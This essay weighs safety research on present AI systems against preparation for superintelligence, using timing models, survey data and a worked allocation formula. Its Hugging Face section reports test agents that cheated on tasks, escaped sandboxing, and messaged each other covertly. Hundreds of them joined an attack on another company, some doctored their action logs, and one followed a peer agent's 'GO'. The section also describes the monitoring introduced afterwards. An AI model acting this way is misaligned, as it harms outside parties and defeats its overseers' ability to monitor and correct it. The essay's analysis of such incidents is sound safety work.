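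OpenAI partly anticipated the objection, since the same statement warns that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. The continuous view is still a good reason to study present systems, but a smooth benchmark curve doesn't show how much of what researchers learn from them will apply to much stronger systems.

The word "AGI" still matters in OpenAI's charter because OpenAI promises there to help a rival that is close to AGI. If OpenAI kept that promise, many researchers would change employer or project because of a forecast about AGI. If OpenAI maintained that it had already built AGI with Astra, no rival could get there first, and the promise would no longer apply. However, OpenAI uses a different trigger when it discusses slowing down the whole field. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it asks whether developers should slow down as they approach systems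 capable of recursive self-improvement.

### When to do the work

Whether to study today's systems or prepare for later ones is partly a question of timing, which researchers worked on long before anyone announced AGI. In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord published *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay about when to work on risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. He noted that people have trouble foreseeing distant problems. Someone who spends ten years on a distant danger may learn that it was the wrong danger, that she took the wrong approach, or that others would have solved it anyway. The same ten years of work are worth more later, when she can see the problem clearly.

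Some work gains from an early start, however. Ord describes four kinds of reason:

- A change of direction saves more effort the sooner it comes.
- Skills and better organisation pay off for longer if people acquire them early.
- Recruiting or raising money early can produce many more hours of work later.
- Some research has to go through a long series of steps, each of which depends on the last, and extra people can't do the steps all at once.

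He concluded that most early effort should go to building the field and choosing its direction, and that most research on specific dangers should come later. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. These were rough guesses, and they assumed there were decades remaining, since the expert surveys he cited gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050.

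Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that uncertainty about when AI will arrive affects how to allocate safety work over time. If AI comes early, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each extra person adds more. Only people working now can help in that case, because later researchers can contribute only if AI comes late.

His argument depends on how the benefit of research grows with effort. If nobody knows whether a problem will take 10 researcher-years or 10,000, going from 10 to 20 adds about as much to the chance of success as going from 1,000 to 2,000, because both double the effort. The chance of success therefore grows with the logarithm of the effort, and an extra year of work is worth less the more years other people will contribute.

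To apply this, Cotton-Barratt compared work for AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with work for AI arriving in the five decades after that. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates and used the medians:

| Ratio | Median estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Chance of AI soon, compared with later | 0.22 |
| How relevant work done now would be, soon compared with later | 1.5 |
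| Total work others will do, later compared with soon | 10 |

Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so extra work on early AI was worth about three times as much as extra work on late AI, although early AI seemed less than a quarter as likely. In a second model, where early work attracts more work, which keeps growing until AI arrives, the figure was about 0.66, which favours preparing for late AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models, and favoured giving more attention to early AI, but only weakly.

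That caution was right, because the first model gives about 0.12 with the lowest estimate for each ratio and about 150 with the highest. The structure of the argument is more useful than its output. That structure also applies to the present choice, because Cotton-Barratt's "soon" lasts until 2035, and both Metaculus medians for general AI now fall within that period. Suppose that researchers will do 1,000 researcher-years of work on superintelligence if the transition starts in 2028, and 10,000 if it starts in 2040. An extra year of work now is worth ten times as much in the 2028 case, so that case deserves more attention than its probability alone suggests.

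Ord's argument about nearsightedness, by contrast, favours work on systems that researchers can already test. Researchers can apply both considerations without deciding whether AGI has arrived, as long as they have an estimate, even a very uncertain one, of when a specific danger might arise.

### Dividing the effort

Cotton-Barratt assumed that work on early AI does nothing for late AI, which he admitted was unrealistic. The choice between working on present systems and working on the transition depends heavily on whether work on present systems likewise does little for the transition. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much.

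Let *x* be the share of safety effort that goes to present systems, so that 1 − *x* goes to the transition. Let *c* be the carry-over, the share of the value of work on present systems that remains when systems are much more capable. At *c* = 0.5, for example, two researchers studying today's models do as much for the transition as one who works on it directly. The transition then receives 1 − *x* directly and *cx* indirectly. With logarithmic returns, the total benefit is

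$$a\log x + b\log(1 - x + cx)$$

The weights *a* and *b* represent how much good it does to increase the effort on each problem by a given proportion. They depend on how bad the harms would be, how likely they are, and how much research can reduce them. The best split is the one at which moving a little effort either way gains nothing:

$$\frac{a}{x} = \frac{b(1-c)}{1-(1-c)x}$$

Solving for *x* gives

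$$x = \frac{a}{(a+b)(1-c)}$$

If the answer is above 1, all the effort should go to present systems. The table shows the best share of effort for present systems under three views of how much the transition matters.

| Weight on the transition | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.25 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal to present systems (*b* = *a*) | 50% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Three times as much (*b* = 3*a*) | 25% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
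| Nine times as much (*b* = 9*a*) | 10% | 13% | 20% | 40% |

According to the middle row, someone who gives the transition three times the weight of present systems should still put everything into present systems if three quarters of the value carries over. When a researcher moves from the transition to present systems, work on the transition loses the equivalent of only a quarter of a researcher, while work on present systems gains a whole one.

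By the same reasoning, if *c* = 0.5 and 25 of 100 researchers study present systems, the transition gets the equivalent of 87.5 researchers, 75 directly and 12.5 through carry-over. If 50 study present systems, it gets the equivalent of 75. Doubling the work on present systems therefore reduces the effective work on the transition by only about 14%.

The model leaves a lot out. It treats researchers as interchangeable and ignores any benefit to present systems from work on the transition. It also assumes that every project on present systems has the same carry-over, although a filter for one kind of spam surely has less than a method for detecting deception. Carry-over could even be negative if work on present systems made developers overconfident or helped them build stronger systems sooner. With *b* = 3*a* and *c* = −0.25, the best share for present systems falls to 20%. Because the formula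 divides a fixed total, someone choosing a career also has to know how others are dividing their time. If the best share is 50% and the field already puts 80% into present systems, the next researcher should work on the transition.

The formula does not include the verdict on AGI, but evidence for that verdict may also change someone's estimate of *a*, *b* or *c*. For example, Astra's skill at unfamiliar games might persuade a researcher that the transition is closer and that *b* should be higher. That skill is equally strong evidence whether or not she calls Astra an AGI. Researchers who accept the same three numbers should therefore divide the effort in the same way, even if they disagree about AGI. Suppose instead that two researchers agree that AGI has arrived and that the transition matters three times as much, but one thinks nothing carries over and the other thinks three quarters does.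 The first would put 25% of the effort into present systems, and the second would put all of it there.

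## The case for putting present systems first

People who want safety research to concentrate on present systems start from the harm those systems do now. Their argument doesn't depend on whether any system is AGI, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Present systems already cause serious harm or threaten to.
2. People can observe this harm, so researchers get feedback on whether a remedy works.
3. Too few researchers work on it.
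4. A society that learns to withstand harm from present systems will also be better protected against later ones.
5. So safety research should put present systems first.

The argument concludes that present systems should come before superintelligence, but some of its premises don't compare the two. Someone could agree that present systems do serious harm and that too few people study it, yet think the harm from superintelligence would be worse and is even more neglected. The premises about feedback and later protection therefore matter most, because they give reasons to prefer one kind of work over the other.

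Some of the everyday harm from present systems has already led to lawsuits. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) mentions suits accusing Character.ai of making addictive chatbots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and nearly 30 copyright suits against AI developers. It also cites Anthropic's own report that people had used Claude for recruitment fraud and malware. The best evidence that present systems could cause greater harm came in July 2026.

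### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do, but it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model that the company never planned to release.

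Some of the 898 tasks were impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They got access to the internet and left messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. OpenAI later let two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. Other agents then worked their way into OpenAI's research systems, until a security alert on 19 July.

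The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had found a way to produce the flags within hours, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). That is only mildly reassuring, because agents joined the attack even after noting in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. One stopped on the grounds that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, but continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. A few agents refused to take part.

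OpenAI identified four kinds of misaligned behaviour: cheating, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting other agents' goals. Impossible tasks contributed heavily to this behaviour, since 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. Cheating and secret communication had also become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and OpenAI thinks training may have reinforced the cheating.

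OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly. It now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. Wijk and colleagues did not assess these changes, which were outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

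The direct damage was modest. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. The incident supports the first premise mainly by showing that agents pose a threat, since they can break into another company without anyone telling them to.

### What "deployed" should cover

People often describe this side of the debate as caring about deployed AI, meaning AI that customers can use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't deployed in that sense. OpenAI's account shows how much its protection varied from one setting to another at the time:

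| Setting | Who sets the tasks | Protection in July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public release | Customers | Safety instructions, classifiers and automatic review of actions |
| Internal use | Employees | Monitoring of reasoning for most use of coding agents |
| Training | Developers | Monitoring of reasoning in many of the largest runs |
| Testing | Evaluators | No monitoring of reasoning in the tests that led to the attack |

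After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the harness and instructions that ChatGPT customers get. Someone who studied only the released product could therefore have badly underestimated how often the same model would compromise infrastructure in a test.

The safer rule is to count as deployed any system that uses tools and could do serious harm if its containment failed. Counting only systems that can affect people outside the company is riskier because the company may misjudge which ones can. OpenAI wrongly believed that these agents couldn't. Under the safer rule, "present systems first" covers training and testing as well as products, and much of the urgent work is inside AI companies, where few outsiders can do it.

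### How much researchers can learn from harm

The aftermath of the attack illustrates the kind of feedback described in the second premise. Investigators could read what the agents wrote, identify the tasks that triggered their behavior, and measure what difference a safeguard made, which nobody can do for a superintelligence.

The feedback was slow, though. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and getting internet access they weren't allowed to have, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know about the message board.

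Tests can also overstate how well a remedy works. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved its monitors after studying the incident, with those behaviours in mind. Their success on the July records is therefore weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of misbehaviour, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

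METR wants independent investigators to find out whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the planned fixes address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI began releasing Astra less than eight weeks after the attack, so a model's successor may already be in use by the time investigators understand why the earlier model failed.

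AI systems may also become harder to observe. The agents researched how to alter the records of their own actions because they expected the scorer to read those records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the records the researchers evaluated, although only on a small scale. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". It could be the last if later systems became better at hiding such attacks. Feedback is an advantage of working on present systems, but it depends on the systems remaining fairly easy to observe.

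### Whether the work is neglected

Strauss and colleagues tested the claim of neglect by counting papers. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the model sorted into eight topics. When a paper had authors at several institutions, they divided credit for it according to each institution's share of the authors.

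The companies' safety work was concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words associated with particular risks in actual use:

| Risk or setting | University papers | Company papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
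| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together, these areas accounted for 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. These percentages are misleadingly low because they are shares of all generative AI research, including papers that only describe a better model. Under the same method of dividing credit, the companies published roughly 255 safety papers, about four times as many as the 67 in the risk areas. The search also covered only titles and abstracts, and it couldn't find work that companies didn't publish. OpenAI, for example, could monitor its own agents extensively without producing a paper.

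The larger problem is that Strauss and colleagues compare research before and after release, and most research before release is also about present systems. When a company trains an existing chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, or tests whether it can write malware, the work counts as "pre-deployment" but has little to do with superintelligence. The count is decent evidence that researchers neglect what happens to AI in hospitals, banks and people's private lives, but not that they neglect present systems in favour of the transition.

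Strauss and colleagues found research on the safety of agents "notably absent" from the companies' output. That gap looks significant in hindsight, because hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face together sixteen months after the study's data ended.

Experts were worried about agents too. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked 515 researchers to rate technical research areas between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 did so. From a list of 105 areas, respondents rated those they knew about for importance and tractability, each on a scale from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. It was tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The survey ranked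 areas by multiplying their average importance and tractability scores. The table shows the top five, followed by two that experts considered important but harder to advance.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Ratings of importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
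| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Monitoring agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Secure computing and isolated environments | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

The order of the top areas means very little. If one of the three people who gave the first area a 5 for importance had given it a 3, it would have dropped to sixth place. The surveyors left out governance and social questions, and by asking only about severe harm they mostly excluded problems like biased hiring. But monitoring agents received more ratings than the areas ranked near it, and concern about the security of test environments was justified, since that security failed in July 2026.

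The survey supports a lot of work on present systems, because researchers can only test and monitor models that exist. However, the surveyors explain the ranking by saying that experts want society to be ready for sudden advances in harmful abilities. Much of this research uses present systems to prepare for later ones, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side of the debate.

Another objection to the claim of neglect is that companies will fix present faults anyway, because they lose customers when their products fail, so independent researchers should work on problems that no customer is paying to solve. This is convincing for faults that users notice and dislike, such as a coding assistant that deletes files, but much less so for faults that users like. Strauss and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes preferred a well-written, flattering answer to a correct one, so a company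 that followed its customers' preferences could make this problem worse.

Companies also have weaker reasons to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers, such as someone whose face appears in a fake video. A company that studies harm from its own product may create evidence for a lawsuit. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal tests lacked protections that its customers had, and the victim was another company. OpenAI had a technical reason for the difference, and its response was expensive. Still, the objection leaves independent researchers plenty of work on present systems, mainly where the harm is profitable or falls on outsiders. This work requires data on how people use the systems, so Strauss and colleagues recommend that companies give accredited researchers access.

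### Whether the stakes are smaller

A second objection is that even serious harm from present systems is small compared with human extinction. Suppose one project has an even chance of preventing 10,000 deaths from present systems, which saves 5,000 lives on average. Another lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people by one in ten million, which saves 800 lives on average. If it lowers the chance by one in a million instead, it saves 8,000 and is the better project. Nobody can measure such a small change in probability, though people can eventually check whether the first project worked. That is a reason to distrust the comparison, but not to assume that it favours present systems.

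Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions whether the two kinds of harm are separate. Most writing about existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects, imagines a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh calls this the *decisive* type. In the *accumulative* type, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems that society depends on, until a shock that society could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where the harm comes from the total of many emissions that each matter little.

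Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 that requires neither superintelligence nor AGI in any demanding sense. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Governments have extended surveillance, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, a government that people no longer trust will have trouble organising help for the unemployed.

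The scenario shows how such a collapse could happen, but not how likely it is. The outcome depends mostly on whether society repairs damage as fast as AI causes it. Suppose a society can absorb 20 units of damage before it collapses and can repair 5 units a year. If AI causes 4 units a year, no damage accumulates. If it causes 6, the society collapses after 20 years, and reducing the damage by one unit a year would prevent the collapse. Work on ordinary harms could therefore be worth far more than the harm it directly prevents, but only if society is near the point where it can no longer keep up. People have recovered from wars and depressions, so the claim that AI has brought us near that point needs evidence.

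Accumulative risk is also hard to reconcile with the premise about feedback. Hugging Face could tell that someone had broken into its servers, but if public trust declines over fifteen years, researchers will have trouble working out how much AI contributed or whether a remedy helped. The harms that are easiest to study are mostly sudden and limited, while the strongest reply to the objection about stakes relies on slow harms with many causes.

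### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that AGI is not a milestone, have also made the best-known case for resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover. Their 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, proposes resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk from AI. They expect slow change under human control and think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is incoherent. If they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm without any benefit, while better hospitals and more secure networks would still be useful.

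Narayanan and Kapoor think AI mostly amplifies dangers that society was already neglecting, such as pandemics. A 2019 report estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost one or two dollars per person a year in most countries, but governments didn't pay for it before or after Covid-19. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in an even worse state, because hardly anyone in the field studies catastrophic failures.

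A great advantage of resilience is that nobody has to predict which system will cause a disaster, or whether an AI or a person will be behind it. For example, the attack on Hugging Face used login credentials that people had left exposed on the public internet. Removing them would have hindered human criminals too.

How well resilience protects against much stronger systems depends on whether those systems adapt to the defences. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is safer against both a teenage hacker and a frontier model. But a superintelligence trying to cause harm could keep searching for weaknesses the defenders had missed, so a defence that stops nearly every attack may still fail. Narayanan and Kapoor can dismiss this case because they don't expect such an opponent. Someone who sees even a 5% chance of one emerging can still support resilience, but has a reason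 to want other protection too.

The case for resilience also supports a somewhat different conclusion from putting present systems first. Vaccine factories and backup power aren't AI safety research, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI's contribution to biological risk as a problem for alignment researchers to solve. If they are right, governments should spend more on public health and security. Unless an alignment researcher is willing to change fields, that gives her little guidance on whether to study today's models or superintelligence.

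### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some people who put present systems first also say that warnings about extinction distract from the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed participants five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

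The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such difference. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

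The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments to support its general claim that one worry about AI seldom displaces another. Gilardi says in a University of Zurich report on the study that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". This seems reasonable for public opinion, though I say so only for the short term because the experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, not years of news coverage.

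Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give campaigners a different reason to talk about present harms. They argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. That may be good advice for a campaign, but an extra researcher wouldn't necessarily do the most good by working on the subject that worries the public most.

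The experiments also can't show whether existential risk has drawn money and researchers away from present harms. People can worry about both, but researchers have limited time to divide between them. Strauss and colleagues claim that ideas about existential risk, along with commercial motives, shifted company research away from harm in actual use. Their count of papers is compatible with this, but commercial motives alone could have produced the same pattern. A better test would be to check whether funders who increased their spending on existential risk reduced their grants for work on present harms.

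## The case for putting the transition to superintelligence first

People who would put the transition first worry mainly about harm that hasn't happened yet. They argue that AI will probably go far beyond human ability, perhaps quickly, and that some of the mistakes people might make on the way would be irreversible. They can accept that present systems do damage, and their argument doesn't depend on AGI having arrived.

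### What counts as superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term widely known, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". An AI only slightly better than the best people at everything wouldn't meet this definition.

Bostrom also describes three forms that superintelligence could take. One does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Another consists of many lesser minds that together achieve far more than any existing group of people. The third thinks better than humans do. AI companies can already run thousands of copies of a model at once, so one of the first two forms could appear before any single copy is smarter than the smartest person.

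"Greatly exceeds" is vague, and the AI Futures Project's "twice as much" rule tries to fix the margin. In symbols, if *M* is the median professional's ability at a task, *B* the best human's and *S* the AI's, the AI needs

$$S - B \geq 2(B - M)$$

at virtually all cognitive tasks. The required lead therefore depends on how much people differ. If the best proofreader is only slightly better than the median one, a small lead is enough, whereas in mathematics the AI would have to be enormously better than the best mathematician.

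### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Elon Musk's announcement of superintelligence was prompted by a report from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge published his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers and had gone unproved since 1859. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts of the argument. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that Anthropic had said in August it didn't expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

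Some early coverage called the claim unverified, but that was soon out of date. Because the proof was in Lean, other people could check it by computer. The day after Alpöge's announcement, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, said that they had full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had established:

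1. The statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had tried it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checkers, some by outside contributors and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

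The last check addresses the possibility that Lean itself has a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that only a small piece of software, the kernel, checks the logic, and that a mistake in one version of it is unlikely to recur in another. Two of the checkers have also been formally proven unable to accept a false proof. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had seen at least three verifications besides his own. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that another team has since compressed the 17 million lines to about 76,000 and also called the proof correct.

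The theorem is therefore almost certainly true, but hardly anyone understands why. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, so this isn't really a proof. They may be right about what mathematicians should value, but the lack of insight should not reassure anyone about safety, because a system that finds correct answers nobody can explain is harder to supervise than one whose reasoning people can follow.

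Musk's conclusion doesn't follow on either definition of superintelligence. A person and a model together produced one result in one field. This is good evidence that the pair did something the best mathematicians had failed to do, but very little evidence about virtually all other domains. Current systems also have cognitive weaknesses, such as learning unreliably from months of work. Musk's claim therefore fails even if LeCun's example of driving is excluded as partly physical under the AI Futures Project's definition, which counts only cognitive tasks.

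Alexandr Wang of Meta thinks the proof shows that AI has enough raw intelligence for nearly every field, and that what it lacked in other fields was specialised knowledge and context. He infers that models will be able to automate all of AI research, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

However, mathematical proofs are easier to check than work in most fields. A model can try thousands of arguments and needs only one to succeed, because Lean will reject the flawed ones. AI researchers can measure whether a new training method makes a model more accurate, but a large experiment takes weeks and costs a lot of money. In safety research, it may be years before anyone discovers that an idea was wrong. The proof is therefore a stronger reason to expect rapid automation of the parts of AI research with quick, reliable tests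 than of the rest.

### The argument

Reduced to its premises, the case for putting the transition first goes roughly like this:

1. AI's abilities will not stop at the human level.
2. AI systems can take over the research that improves AI.
3. If they do, AI could improve faster than researchers, companies and governments can respond.
4. Some of the failures that might follow would be irreversible.
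5. People therefore have to prepare before the transition, and they can do useful preparation now.
6. So safety research should put the transition first.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. Human brains have to run on about 20 watts and fit inside a skull, and nothing suggests that evolution reached the limit of possible intelligence. In a report on the path from AGI to superintelligence, researchers at Google DeepMind describe a continuum of ability that extends far beyond people. A superintelligence would face limits such as the speed of light and the energy cost of computation, but it could still be more capable than any human organisation. The researchers doubt that the change would happen in a single overnight leap, though they don't rule out runaway acceleration. Someone can therefore accept the first premise without believing that the change will be fast.

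Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what goes wrong. A carmaker can recall cars with faulty brakes, but a developer may be unable to recall an AI that has copied itself to other people's computers and resists being switched off. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control. People could also use a superintelligence to seize power and keep it. The argument requires only that some failures be irreversible, not that humanity gets just one try. But irreversibility alone isn't a reason to put the transition first, because the gradual collapse that Kasirzadeh describes would also be permanent.

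That leaves automation and speed, on which there are now some numbers.

### How much AI research AI already does

Companies report rapid growth in the share of their research that AI does:

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code that Claude wrote | Over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
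| Agents' work per day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation | 3.1 days by mid-August 2026 | OpenAI |
| "Automated research intern" | Goal reached by September 2026 | OpenAI |

The companies that sell these models reported all of these figures themselves. The labels also suggest more independence than the systems have. Claude "leads" work under human supervision. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that people still choose research goals, check results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

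OpenAI's ratio of 3.1, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, measures how much work agents do, not how much research they produce. An agent might spend a day on an experiment that a good researcher would have known was pointless. As with software releases, even useful automation has a limited effect while people still do the rest of the work. If AI did 26% of the work instantly, research would go only about 35% faster. AI would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace, and 90% to increase it tenfold.

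Measurements of AI progress don't yet show a sustained doubling in pace. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found in September that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 and Astra, it rose about 16 points a year. These rates are weak evidence about future progress, because much of the work behind Astra was done before August, when Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research.

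OpenAI has published a different measurement that does show progress accelerating. It uses *perplexity*, which measures how unsure a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it had two equally likely options. OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026, but in November the company attributed this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, in which AI helps improve AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

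### Whether the loop could run away

If AI systems did nearly all AI research, better systems would do the next round faster. Researchers call it an *intelligence explosion* if the systems' abilities then grow rapidly. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

Suppose each round of improvement doubles the systems' ability and so lets them work twice as fast. Each doubling is also harder than the last, because researchers find the easy improvements first. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, each round will take 75% as long as the one before. Rounds of 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on add up to less than four years, however many there are. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, each round will take 50% longer than the one before, and progress will slow down.

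The first case has infinitely many rounds in four years, which no real process could complete. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) studies what it would take to come close. Growth can head for infinity at a definite date only if the *generation time*, the time it takes to go round the loop once, rapidly approaches zero. Ord shows that this is harder than recent economic models imply. He also describes a neglected kind of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

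Counting rounds makes the difference clear. In each row of the table below, the first round takes a year and every round doubles the systems' ability.

| Length of the rounds | Rounds after 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always one year | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Half as long as the last, but never under a month | 5 | 17 | 29 |
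| Half as long as the last, with no minimum | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

Training a large model takes time, so a minimum like the one in the third row is realistic. It rules out infinite growth, but 29 doublings would still multiply ability by more than 500 million. Ord's result is therefore a good reply to anyone who predicts a literal singularity, but a much weaker one to someone who fears a few years of very fast progress. The more important doubt, which nobody can resolve from the mathematics, is whether research would keep yielding doublings at all.

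*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much better software alone could speed up AI progress. It gives about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. The researchers acknowledge that these figures are guesses, which assume that AI has already fully automated AI research.

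Forecasts of when that might happen have moved earlier. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists in its references a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks many fundamental advances in training could come in quick succession as soon as 2027. He bases this partly on mathematics, where one model upgrade was followed by a rush of answers to old problems.

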